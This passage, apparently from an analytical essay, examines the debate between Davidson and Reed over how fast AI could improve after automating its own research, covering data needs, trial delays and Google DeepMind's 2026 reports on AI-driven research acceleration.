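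Each task also needs enough outcomes to show an improvement. By the earlier formula, detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% takes about 400 outcomes for each version, so comparing two versions on 59 tasks takes about 47,000 outcomes. This is very little compared with the data models train on, but much more than a quick check would use. Better sample efficiency doesn't reduce the number, because the formula doesn't depend on how the system learned. Only a larger improvement would take fewer outcomes to detect.

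### A thousand people for four months

Davidson accepts that AI will need real data to learn most jobs after a software intelligence explosion, but expects this data to be quick to collect. In Davidson's example, if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job.

However, none of these recordings would last longer than four months. Suppose each person works on one case at a time and starts a new one as soon as the last one ends. If a case takes L months from the first decision to the outcome, the number that both begin and end during the recording is about

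1,000 × (4 − L)/L

for L up to four months, and zero after that.

| Time from decision to outcome | Complete cases recorded |
|---|---|
| One week | about 16,000 |
| One month | 3,000 |
| Three months | about 330 |
| Four months or more | 0 |

The plan would therefore work well for customer support and badly for hiring managers, whose choices may take a year to judge. Some long projects would finish during the recording, but the decisions that shaped them would predate it. Old files could supply part of the missing record, if companies have kept them and are willing to share them.

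The recordings also show only what people did, so they don't measure how well an AI system would do the same job. A developer could hold some back and check whether the system predicts each person's next action, but this rewards imitation. If the system would have chosen differently, the recording doesn't contain the outcome of that choice. To measure whether the system is better than the people it learned from, someone has to let it work and wait for the results.

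Davidson sees access as the larger uncertainty, because companies may refuse to share data that give them an advantage over competitors. Davidson expects AI companies to pay very high prices for such data, or to train a separate system for each company and keep it from competitors. Distrust, resistance from employees and the law could still prevent a deal. Overall, Davidson guesses that AI will be able to do most of the work in competitive industries less than a year after the software intelligence explosion. This guess excludes elections and drugs that take decades to show an effect.

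### No progress, slower progress or mismeasured progress

Suppose an isolated system's score on a negotiation test rises from 40 to 80 in a year. If later trials with real negotiators show that its skill is still 40, it made no progress. If they show 60, it made progress, but the test overstated it. If its skill reaches 80 only after three years of work with real clients, progress is slower than the forecast.

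Reed makes all three claims at different points. Reed warns that an isolated system would only appear to approach superintelligence, which suggests that it would make no progress outside its tests. Reed's question about Claude 8 is about measurement. Reed concludes that superintelligence will arrive later, through deployment, which is a claim about speed.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Claude 9 may be better at politics even if Claude 8 can't tell. A general improvement in reasoning could help with politics even though nobody measured it, and selection on an inaccurate test can produce real gains, as it does when errors are normally distributed. To show that there would be no progress, Reed would also have to show that what the tests reward doesn't help with the real skill, or damages it.

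Davidson mainly argues that a shortage of data won't stop progress, but concedes that it will slow progress down. AI learned existing research techniques from millions of human-written explanations, and it won't have these for the new techniques it invents. Improving training data will also become harder once the data are better than anything human experts can produce. Davidson would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion, but thinks that a lack of data could significantly delay its start.

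Davidson also argues that such delays won't prevent progress from accelerating, because they lengthen each step by about the same proportion. That is correct if the delays are proportional, but a trial in the outside world may take a fixed time instead. The table shows both kinds of delay for four steps that, without delays, would each take half as long as the one before.

| Step | No delay | Every step 50% longer | Four-month trial added to every step |
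|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 4.5 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 2.25 months | 5.5 months |

With the trial, no step can take less than four months. The system could start the next step before the results arrive, but it would be relying on its internal tests in the meantime. For AI research, most checks can take place inside the company and may speed up along with the research. The fixed delay matters for skills that can only be tested in the outside world.

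The two sides agree on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both think that superintelligence is possible, that today's trained models transfer poorly, and that AI will need real data to do most jobs. Bradley commented on drafts of both essays. Transformer concludes that the dispute is mostly about timing. One side thinks AI could begin to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while the other thinks the necessary advances might take five years, 20 years or longer. Both expect some delays regardless, since even a superintelligent system might have to wait decades to learn which drugs slow ageing.

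### What Google reported in late 2026

AI companies have begun to report whether AI is speeding up their own research. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian article about the report, AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's input. The share of changes delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

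DeepMind also tracks an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April and by 0.118 afterwards, about 30% faster. The difference was not statistically significant, so the acceleration may not be real. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power. The report also drew on a survey of 12 senior staff, whose impressions may be no more reliable than those of the developers who misjudged their own speed in METR's trial.

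In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he gave no details of how Google uses self-improvement, and that he also credited much of the progress to investments and decisions made six or seven months earlier.

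The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. The October report covered Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was also discussing three other models. AI can also contribute a lot to a model without making progress measurably faster, for instance if the remaining human work or a shortage of chips limits the pace. In October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that agents already work with researchers on many parts of model development but that the industry is "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement.

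Google also has a financial interest in how people see its progress. The Next Web reports that DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called self-improvement a key part of the case for investing in AI and admitted that current revenue can't sustain the spending. The October figures are more informative than the interview because they show what DeepMind measured, but an index of tests has the same weakness as the tests in it.

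Neither account shows what an isolated system could do. According to Xataka, Google's privacy notice allows the company to train models on Gemini conversations when a user's history setting is on. Any acceleration at Google could therefore come partly from the outside feedback that Reed considers essential.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement to a lack of strong evidence. In a more direct test of transfer, agents would develop a learning algorithm using only digital tasks and then stop changing it. Outsiders would choose real jobs the agents had not seen, give the algorithm the same few weeks of training as new employees, and compare its work with theirs. Researchers could run this test now for jobs with quick results, such as customer support.
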